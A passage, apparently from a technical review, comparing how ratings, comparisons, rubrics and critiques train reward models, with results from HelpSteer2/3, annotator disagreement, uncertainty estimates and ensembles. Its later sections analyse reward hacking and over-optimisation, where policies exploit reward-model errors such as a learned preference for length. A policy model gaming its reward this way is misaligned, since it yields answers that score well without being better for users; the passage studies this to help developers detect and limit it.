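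The margin and scaled losses can also favor different responses. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish three pairs, so it gives them all the same reward gap between the short and long answers. In two pairs, the short answer is slightly better, and in the third, the long answer is much better. The plain loss is smallest when the short answer's reward is 0.69 higher, and the margin loss when it is 1.03 higher. The scaled loss is smallest when the long answer's reward is 0.41 higher, because one strong preference outweighs two slight ones. Under the margin loss, the gradient from a single pair with respect to the reward gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however strong the preference.

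Scaling the loss therefore makes sense only if the grades reflect how much a difference matters. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines encouraged this by telling annotators to use "much better" when only one answer was correct, and "slightly better" only when the answers were equally correct. A wrong date would then count three times as much as a minor difference in clarity. A developer who scales the loss this way can no longer read the reward gap as an estimate of how many people prefer a response.

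### Results with a 70-billion-parameter model

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench and on its Chat-Hard section, which is meant to test whether a model can distinguish excellent answers from good ones.

| Labels and training | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 |
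| Ratings of five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss, starting from the helpfulness model | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Written justifications, then the choice | 88.1 | 82.2 |
| Choice only, same generative set-up | 90.0 | 80.0 |

RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so each overall score has a sampling error of about half a point. The 0.3-point gap between helpfulness ratings and scaled comparisons is well within that error, which fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the format hardly matters as long as training uses all the information in the labels. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some overlap between the formats, since *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) derives a bound showing that reducing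 the squared error on ratings also limits errors in ordering pairs.

The scores are less precise than the sampling error suggests. For each method, the researchers tried three learning rates, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench, and reported the best result. They also chose the weights for the five attributes on RewardBench, yet the five-attribute model did no better than the model trained on helpfulness alone. The amount of data was not fully matched, because the comparison models did not learn from the undecided pairs.

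Training on ratings and then on comparisons gave the best result, raising the score from 93.0 with ratings alone to 93.7. The reverse order gave only 92.2. Bradley-Terry training on the comparisons had spread the rewards over a range of roughly −35 to 5, so the model began the rating stage far from the 0-to-4 scale. Replacing the human comparisons with ones computed from the ratings gave 92.9, no better than ratings alone. The human comparisons therefore seem to have added information that the ratings lacked, although the gain is not much larger than the sampling error.

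Learning to write the justifications lowered accuracy from 90.0, with the choice alone, to 88.1. This is evidence against having a model imitate about 23,500 loosely structured explanations, but not against critiques in general. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) later used reinforcement learning in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to train a model to write a critique before giving a score. With the full dataset, it was right on 82.7% of RM-Bench and 75.1% of JudgeBench, compared with 78.5% and 68.9% for a Bradley-Terry model. However, the two had different starting models, and the critique method failed when the researchers tried it on the Bradley-Terry model's starting model. Scoring a response with a critique also took over 100 times as much computation.

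### What a high RewardBench score concealed

These scores are from 2024, and RewardBench no longer separates strong reward models, the best of which exceeded 95% by May 2025. The HelpSteer3-Preference paper also notes that RewardBench contains accidental clues. In its mathematics section, for instance, correct and incorrect solutions present their final answers in different formats.

The best reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. It scored 70.7 on RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues' RLBFF paper reports that it was right on only 43.1% of the hard pairs, where the worse response has the more attractive style. RewardBench accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reward model's preference for style, which is one of the main points of dispute in comparing the formats.

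The RLBFF paper also includes a newer matched comparison of two reward models. One learned from ordinary comparisons in HelpSteer3. The other learned from a single yes-or-no label, which was yes if all three annotators found a response at least mostly helpful and no if all three found it less helpful than that.

| RM-Bench pairs | Comparisons | Helpful or not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.5% | 79.9% |
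| Easy | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| Hard | 64.2% | 72.2% |

The overall scores are close, but the models made different mistakes. The model trained on comparisons did better when the good answer also had the better style and worse when it didn't, as one would expect if comparisons introduce more bias towards style. However, requiring all three annotators to agree may also have made the yes-or-no labels cleaner.

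The source of the comparisons can matter at least as much as the format. HelpSteer3-Preference trained one Bradley-Terry model on English and coding data and another on multilingual data, which annotators from a different company had judged. When both responses were concise, the two models were about equally accurate. Making the wrong response longer lowered the English and coding model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4.

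### Forty smaller models

Ratings had a large advantage with smaller models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models from each of 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, one on the five HelpSteer2 ratings and one on the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Training on ratings gave a higher RewardBench score for 37 of the 40 chat models, and the average score across all 40 was 75.6 with ratings and 62.6 with comparisons.

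The comparison data left out undecided pairs, which the ratings covered. This may have contributed to the lower scores after training on comparisons, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues had dropped the same pairs in the 70-billion-parameter experiment, where plain Bradley-Terry trailed the five-attribute model by only 0.9 points. Missing ties also can't easily explain failures on obvious differences, because near-equal pairs should contribute little to learning them. On RewardBench's Chat section, which contrasts good answers with bad ones, Falcon3-7B scored 96.6% after training on ratings and 50.6% after training on comparisons.

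A training failure is more likely. Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry training was much less stable and overfitted more. It also involved far fewer updates to the model's weights. One pass through about 6,800 pairs in batches of 64 gives 106 updates, whereas two passes through roughly 20,000 rated responses give more than 600. Each rated response also supplied five numbers on a known scale, while the comparison models received only the winner of each pair. Part of the gap may therefore come from the shorter training and the information that the plain loss discards.

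Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the starting model gets stronger, which would explain the near tie at 70 billion parameters, but their scores don't clearly support this. They cite Gemma 2 9B as an example, but its gap was 15.8 points, larger than the average of 13.1. Falcon3-10B, their largest model, had a gap of 28.2. The smallest gaps were mostly among the weakest models, which did poorly with either format. Differences in training could explain the contrast between the two studies just as well as model size. For example, Wang and colleagues chose checkpoints by their RewardBench scores, which would have hidden some unstable runs, while Ahrabian and colleagues chose them on separate validation data.

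The loss can also affect results when the labels stay the same. Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers, which learn whether each response won or lost its comparison. On HelpSteer and UltraFeedback data, the classifiers generally did better. A poor result from Bradley-Terry training may therefore be due to the loss rather than the use of comparisons.

### Six types of simulated feedback

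A simulation can match the data exactly by computing every label from one known reward. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this in ten control tasks, most of them with simulated robots that learn to move. They generated up to 10,000 labels of each of six types:

| Type | Simulated label |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short stretch of behaviour |
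| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | Expert behaviour, which the reward model learns to prefer to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a given stretch |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups |

With error-free labels, descriptions and descriptive preferences usually produced the best agents. Demonstrations did best in one swimming task, and other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons in several tasks. Descriptions had an unusual advantage because they gave the reward model true average rewards for thousands of situations, which a person would find hard to provide.

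Metz and colleagues then added noise to the feedback. The rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward, while those learned from descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agents, especially with corrections. The researchers suggest that the noise may have kept the reward model from overfitting to tiny differences. They set the noise by formula, at levels they considered comparable for each type of feedback, so the experiment shows how well each type tolerates a given amount of error, but not whether people make more errors when they rate or when they compare.

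Averaging the predictions of all six types' reward models matched the best single type in one running task. In a walking task, the average did no better than a typical single type, and giving less weight to uncertain predictions didn't reliably help. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together. Ratings followed by comparisons worked well in HelpSteer2-Preference, but these results give no reason to expect that adding formats will always help.

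### Accuracy and the trained policy

Two reward models with the same accuracy can overrate different bad responses, so matched accuracy doesn't settle which format leads to the better policy.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, reward model accuracy and policy quality diverged. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B with each of three Bradley-Terry reward models, using the same algorithm. Before this training, the model had a win rate of 62.4% on Arena Hard, where an LLM judge compares a policy's answers with those of an older model.

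| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and coding data | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Best model from HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7% |

The most accurate reward model on RM-Bench produced the weakest of the three policies. The JudgeBench ranking matched the best policy but reversed the other two. The LLM judge may explain part of this mismatch. Length had more influence on the English reward model's scores, and if the judge had the same bias, it would have favoured the resulting policy whether or not its answers were better.

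The reinforcement learning algorithm can also matter more than a few points of reward model accuracy. With the 94.1-point reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference, PPO produced a policy that scored 58.6% on Arena Hard, while REINFORCE produced one that scored 85.0%. Metz and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the agent performed. In one task, an agent performed poorly even though its learned reward correlated highly with the true reward. In another, agents came close to expert performance despite a low correlation.

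Two sets of labels that produce similarly accurate reward models can also produce policies that perform very differently. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons and on comparisons computed from ratings, and the human comparisons gave only 0.8 points higher accuracy. When they used DPO to train policies directly on each set, the human comparisons gave a length-adjusted win rate of 40.4% on AlpacaEval, another test with an LLM judge. The computed comparisons gave 32.6%, below the starting model's 38.1%. DPO uses no separate reward model, so this result is evidence about the labels, not about reward model exploitability.

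A direct test would train policies against reward models that differ only in format. The RLBFF paper comes close. Its policy scored 55.6% on a newer version of Arena Hard, compared with 47.5% for a policy trained on Bradley-Terry rewards from the same prompts and responses. But the RLBFF reward model reasoned in writing before each judgment and the Bradley-Terry model did not, so the difference can't be attributed to format alone.

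## What each format can say about reward uncertainty

A reward model normally returns a single number, with no indication of how reliable it is. The number can be unreliable because annotators disagree about the response, for example if half of them like four-paragraph answers and half find them tiresome. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model was trained on too few similar responses, as when it scores a legal contract after training mostly on trivia. Collecting more labels helps with a lack of data, but it only measures the split more precisely when people's tastes differ.

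No elicitation format records uncertainty from a lack of data, because that uncertainty depends on how a new response compares with the whole training set. Developers have to estimate it from the reward model itself. Formats differ in what they record about disagreement, and a single forced comparison per pair records none directly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that an annotator who picks A produces the same label whether 51% or 99% of people would agree. A reward model trained on such labels can estimate how many people would agree only by pooling similar pairs.

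### What a split vote can mean

Several votes on a pair show that people disagree, but not why. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that anonymous forced choices, however many a developer collects, cannot distinguish between three explanations for an even split. Every annotator may be choosing at random, half may always prefer A while the other half always prefer B, or everyone may consider the responses tied and pick one only because the interface requires it.

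A tie option reveals the hidden ties, and asking the same annotator twice reveals lasting disagreement. Let $D_{diff}$ be the probability that two different annotators disagree, and $D_{same}$ the probability that one annotator gives two different answers. The amount of lasting disagreement is then

$$\tau = 2\,(D_{diff} - D_{same})$$

If everyone chooses at random, both probabilities are 50% and $\tau$ is 0. If annotators split evenly into two groups with fixed, opposing preferences, different annotators still disagree half the time, but nobody changes their answer, so $\tau$ is 1.

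This assumes that annotators answer afresh the second time. If they remember their first answer, random choices will look like lasting preferences. The method also needs a lot of data. Saravanan and colleagues simulated 512 forced choices per pair, plus up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 judgments with a tie option. Human datasets usually have at most five judgments per pair, so they allow such estimates only as averages over many pairs.

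The table shows what each format records about disagreement if several people judge the same responses.

| Format | What it shows | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Forced comparisons | How the votes split | Whether the cause is noise, taste or indecision |
| Comparisons with ties | How many people have no preference | Whether the other votes split because of noise or taste |
| Graded comparisons | Whether people feel strongly on both sides | Whether they mean the same thing by "much better" |
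| Ratings | The spread of opinion about each response | How much of it comes from differences in strictness |
| Rankings | Which preferences occur together in one person | Which close placements are arbitrary |
| Critiques | The reasons people give | Whether those reasons decided the judgment |
| Rubrics | Disagreement about each criterion | Disagreement about which criteria matter |

The entry for rankings has some theoretical support. Saravanan and colleagues cite a 2025 result that rankings can identify groups with different preferences in a setting where two-way comparisons cannot.

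*When Less Is More* (2025) reports that keeping only the winner of each graded comparison can make the recovered ranking more accurate, especially when the labels are noisy. A developer could train on the winners and still use the grades to measure disagreement.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Strong disagreement is common in human data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref, in which four people made graded comparisons of each pair, and the HelpSteer2 ratings, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out for disagreement. Annotators preferred different responses, with at least one strong preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. There were strong preferences on both sides in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

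The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Disputes over refusals were also common in MultiPref. In some pairs, one response complied and the other refused, and in others both refused in different ways.

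Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The causes they identify are plausible, but nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. If an annotator clicked carelessly on a pair of responses with very different lengths, the researchers could easily have attributed the disagreement to length. When three of the researchers independently classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

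Other researchers treat conflicting labels as errors to remove. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used software to flag suspicious labels in five datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the examples in each. Their own training method leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar examples. This should remove many real mistakes, but such a filter would not distinguish mistakes from minority tastes.

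### Reward models that stay decisive

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when people are divided between them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B. A regression model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner and 0.86 points apart when most called a tie. The gap was 1.22 points when annotators were divided, and 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides.

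They also measured how well each model detected strongly divided pairs, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which people agree. Guessing gives 0.5. For models that output one number per response, a smaller gap between the two responses' rewards counted as more disagreement.

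| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every annotator's label | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression, averaged ratings | – | 0.488 |
| Regression, every annotator's rating | – | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strengths | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating | – | 0.648 |

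Neither Bradley-Terry nor regression models did better than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's label. The results slightly below 0.5 mean that divided pairs tended to have larger gaps, perhaps because they often contain very different responses, such as a full answer and a refusal.

Predicting a distribution of ratings helped identify divisive responses. The best method predicted how likely annotators were to give each rating from 1 to 5, and treated a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 were likely. It picked the preferred response about as accurately as the single-number models (65.9%, against 66.9% to 68.3%). Its AUROC of 0.648 is still too low to classify individual pairs reliably, but it can help a developer choose examples for human review. WildBench is a benchmark scored by an LLM judge, and among the 50 of its prompts that this model rated most divisive, 21 led to disputes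 over whether to comply and eight were unclear requests.

LLM judges were no better at recognising disagreement. One judge declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed and in 73% of those on which they agreed. A single AI annotator can therefore hide disagreement that several people would have revealed.

### Soft labels

Reward models can preserve annotator disagreement simply by training on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each response. If 60% chose A, training on the soft label teaches the model to score A only slightly higher than the other response, while training on the majority label treats A as the clear winner.

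Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, using Llama 3.1 8B and MultiPref. They tested the reward models on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The model trained on soft labels scored 0.234, and the one trained on majority labels scored 0.275. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the model trained on majority labels was overconfident enough to do worse than that.

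Soft labels make the predicted probabilities more realistic, but a small margin is still ambiguous. The margin is zero when two answers are nearly identical, and also when they are very different but people are evenly split between them.

### Why comparisons cannot determine the spread

Gaussian reward models, like the mean-and-variance models above, try to separate these cases by predicting a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response. They assume that its perceived quality varies normally around the mean, as Thurstone did. The probability that people choose response 1 is then

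$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't determine both quantities. With means of 1 and 0 and deviations of 1 and 1, the probability is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.76. With means of 10 and 0 and deviations of 10 and 10, it is $\Phi(10/\sqrt{200})$, which is also 0.76. Multiplying every mean and deviation by the same positive number never changes the predicted choices.

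If one multiplier applied to all responses, best-of-n would choose the same response even with a penalty for uncertainty, because the multiplier would scale the means and the penalties equally. But in reinforcement learning, it would change the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The multiplier could also differ between prompts, like the added constant in the Bradley-Terry model.

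Votes on a single pair are also not enough to identify which response people disagree about, because standard deviations of 1 and 1 give the same preference probability as 1.41 and 0. A developer who wants to penalise divisive responses needs that information.

Ties and graded comparisons solve part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues treated a difference in perceived quality below 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. With these cut-offs, and ignoring any correlation between the two responses, the model with means of 1 and 0 predicts ties 22% of the time, and the model with means of 10 and 0 predicts 2%. The share of ties therefore determines the scale, but it doesn't show which response is divisive.

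### Two thresholds on single responses

Fang and colleagues solve both problems by adding two pass-or-fail judgments of each response on its own. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be a lower and a higher quality threshold, $q_1$ and $q_2$ the probabilities of passing them, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes them with probabilities 0.84 and 0.50. Then $z_1$ is about 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the mean and the deviation are both about 1. If the mean and the deviation were both 10, the response would still pass the lower threshold 84% of the time, but it would pass the higher one 82% of the time instead of 50%.

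Two thresholds amount to a three-level rating of bad, normal or good. Comparisons therefore need some rating information to measure uncertainty, just as the experts' comparisons of Chinese paintings needed ratings to put different categories on one scale.

Most preference datasets have no such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with AI. They scored each response with either a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table shows the accuracy of reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B on MultiPref. The last three rows show the accuracy of the labellers themselves.

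| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 60.4% |
| Gaussian, no thresholds | 78.3% | 60.9% |
| Gaussian, thresholds from Skywork | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| Gaussian, thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 60.5% |
| Gaussian, thresholds from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.1% | 61.0% |
| Skywork alone | 93.1% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 86.1% | 59.3% |
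| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 81.7% | 57.6% |

The thresholds raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points on RewardBench but made almost no difference on PPE-P. Some of the RewardBench gain may simply come from using a stronger model as the labeller, since Skywork alone scored far higher than any of the trained models. But that doesn't easily explain the result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was less accurate than the model trained with its labels.

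These labels also contain little information about disagreement. Each scorer gave a response one fixed score, so the threshold labels contain no differences of opinion about it. The deviation learned from them may partly reflect how hard the scorer's verdict is to predict. The soft labels do contain human disagreement, but Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with exactly even votes. The method recovered the known means and deviations in a simulation where the threshold labels varied as human judgments would. A test with pass-or-fail labels from several people would show whether this also works on real responses.

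### Probabilities for each rating

A normal distribution has one peak, so it can't fully describe the ratings of a response that half of people love and half hate. If half the annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 9, its average rating is 5, the same as for a response that everyone rates 5. A reward model that predicts a probability for each rating can distinguish the two.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a way to train such a model on comparisons. It uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the digits 1 to 9 as its next token. The probability that A beats B is the total probability of all combinations in which A gets the higher rating:

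$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j)$$

Comparisons alone still don't determine the distributions. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the model could always rate A as 5 and rate B as 4 with probability 0.6 and 6 with probability 0.4. Or it could always rate B as 5 and rate A as 6 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. Both versions fit the votes perfectly, but B is the divisive response in the first and A is in the second.

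The paper's remedy is to add labels for absolute quality. Training then shifts probability towards ratings of 1 to 3 for bad responses, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 7 to 9 for good ones. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On RewardBench, it was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% after training with the quality labels as well.

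This is good evidence that quality labels make a model's confidence more realistic. However, the test treats one quality level as correct for each response, so it doesn't measure whether the spread of predicted ratings matches the spread of human opinion.

### Ensembles and lack of data

Developers most often estimate the uncertainty caused by a lack of data by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting weights, samples of the data or final layers. They use the standard deviation of the models' scores as the estimate. For example, if every correct answer in the training data is also short, some models may learn to reward correctness and others brevity. These models will then give different scores to a long correct answer.

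An ensemble can learn from any format, so the need to estimate this kind of uncertainty is not a strong reason to choose one format over another. The starting model matters more. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty and found that model size and initialisation had the largest effects. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling.

Members of an ensemble often make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members had similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

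Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared error limits the benefit. If each of $J$ members has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

If five ensemble members each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average error is 0.68, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. With 100 members it is still 0.60. In their tests, four reward models reduced error only about as much as 1.5 independent ones would. They measured the errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four, so the true figure may be higher than 1.5.

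### Errors on which annotators agree

Some methods subtract a penalty from the reward when uncertainty is high. The penalty cannot catch an error that annotators share. Suppose most annotators don't know when *Frankenstein* first appeared, and they prefer response B to response A because B is more detailed, even though its date is wrong. An ensemble trained on their labels might give A an average score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B an average of 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Subtracting two standard deviations leaves A with 1.0 and B with 2.8. The penalty increases B's lead from 1.0 to 1.8 because the ensemble's scores vary less for the wrong answer.

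No other calculation on the scores would solve the problem, because Afrin and Shihab proved that the same scores could result from a good response judged correctly or a worse response that every member overrates by the same amount. Distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a check of the date, or an additional assumption about the errors.

Measuring annotator disagreement in addition to ensemble disagreement doesn't help when annotators agree on a mistake, because both measures can be small while the reward error is large. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the two measures but assumes that the error is never large when uncertainty is small.

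A penalty may also add little to simple averaging. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The average score selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the average with a penalty for 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The best single model reached 7.5%. This is a weak test, because the language model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why averaging helps, but only to the extent that the average is close to the true reward. Averaging doesn't bring it closer when all the models share an error.

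### What critiques could add

Critiques could show why annotators split on a comparison. If one annotator calls a response "too long" and another calls it "more thorough", they probably differ in taste, and more votes won't resolve the disagreement. If one writes "B gives the wrong year" and the others don't mention the year, a developer can check it and, if the critique is correct, give that annotator's vote more weight.

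The studies above don't test this. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the responses, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* compares its method with critique-writing reward models on accuracy but not on calibration. HelpSteer2-Preference would allow a direct test because several annotators justified their choices on the same pair. Researchers could check whether the written reasons predict which disagreements persist when the same people judge the pair again. But annotators may have made up some of those reasons after choosing, and a critique can't reveal an error that no annotator noticed.

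## What policies learn to exploit under each format

Optimisation makes a policy produce more of whatever its reward model overrates, including responses that every annotator overrated. The elicitation format might change how much reward a policy can gain without giving better answers, in which case developers should look for the most robust format. Or it might change only how the policy gains that reward, for example by writing longer answers under comparisons and covering more checklist items under rubrics. In that case, developers should choose the format whose failures are easiest to detect.

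*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the second view. It argues that every reward signal compresses many human aims into a simple score, so some bad responses score as well as good ones, and strong optimisation finds them. This makes it unlikely that any format is immune, but some formats may still be less exploitable than others because they lose much less information.

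### The over-optimisation curve

The standard measurement of over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised policies against those models, and used the gold model's scores as the measure of true quality.

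Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors take over. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

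The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, quality peaks at about 1,400 samples with a gain of 1.25. If $\beta$ doubles to 0.4, quality peaks at 12 samples and the gain halves. A format that changed how much a policy can exploit the reward model would change these coefficients.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced over-optimisation. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more.

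The gold model always chose the response it scored higher, so its labels contained no errors, but quality still fell. More careful annotators or a better question would therefore not be enough to prevent over-optimisation, because the reward model would still extrapolate wrongly.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what random error in the reward model's scores would do. Suppose the score is the true quality $X$ plus independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected true quality of a response with score $s$ is then

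$$E[X \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of any increase in the score is real improvement. This kind of error wastes some of the optimisation, but true quality keeps rising with the score. For true quality to fall, there must be a different kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become more unusual. A format with less label noise may therefore speed up improvement without preventing the later decline.

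*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reported the same pattern for DPO and similar methods. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a simpler quadratic curve. Later experiments with rubrics produced similar curves.

### Small preferences in comparisons

Even a slight preference for long answers can have a large effect after optimisation. In the French arena votes, answers had 8.3% higher odds of winning for each additional standard deviation of length. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would add $\ln 1.083$, or about 0.08, to the reward for each standard deviation.

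Let $\beta$ again be the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If answer lengths follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, reinforcement learning shifts the average length by $0.08/\beta$ standard deviations. The average answer becomes longer than 79% of the original answers with $\beta = 0.1$, and longer than 94% with $\beta = 0.05$.

In this example, the reward model represents the voters accurately, but votes between ordinary answers don't show where people would stop preferring extra length, and the model extends the trend. The same can happen with a confident tone or agreement with the user. It can also happen with rankings that developers split into pairs, and with ratings if longer answers get slightly higher ones. Comparisons have an additional weakness if annotators are more easily swayed by style when they see two responses together, as Tripathi and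 colleagues found with LLM judges.

Wang, Tian and colleagues suggest that optimisation amplifies these features because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. This would explain why correcting for one feature often isn't enough. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, smaller models relied more on length, but penalising length didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In a 2025 test of a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, true quality still fell during reinforcement learning.

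### Preference models without a scalar reward

Comparisons can be used to train a general preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first, without scoring each response separately. Unlike scalar rewards, this model can represent cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that this flexibility can leave larger errors for a policy to exploit. Suppose annotators judge every pair among $K$ responses to one prompt $n$ times, and each response has a true reward such that

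$$P(i \succ j) = \tfrac{1}{2} + r_i - r_j$$

A general estimator uses only the $n$ votes on a pair to estimate its probability. A reward estimator also uses each response's comparisons with all the others. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error over all pairs is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \quad \text{for the general estimator, and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \quad \text{for the reward estimator.}$$

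The first bound is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. With nine responses, 100 votes per pair and 95% confidence, the bounds are 0.19 and 0.11.

Under these assumptions, the general estimator has a larger typical error, not just a larger upper bound on its error. If all pairs are close to evenly split, the reward estimator's variance for a pair is $2/K$ times the general estimator's, so its standard error with nine responses is about half as large.

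The result assumes that scalar rewards exist. Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The reward estimator then converges on equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair, an error of 17 percentage points that more votes can't reduce. The general estimator's standard error falls below 17 points after about eight votes per pair.

In practice, neural preference models also generalise across similar responses instead of estimating each pair separately, which should narrow the gap. Formenti and colleagues present the argument as a toy example, and their experiments don't compare policies optimised against the two kinds of model.

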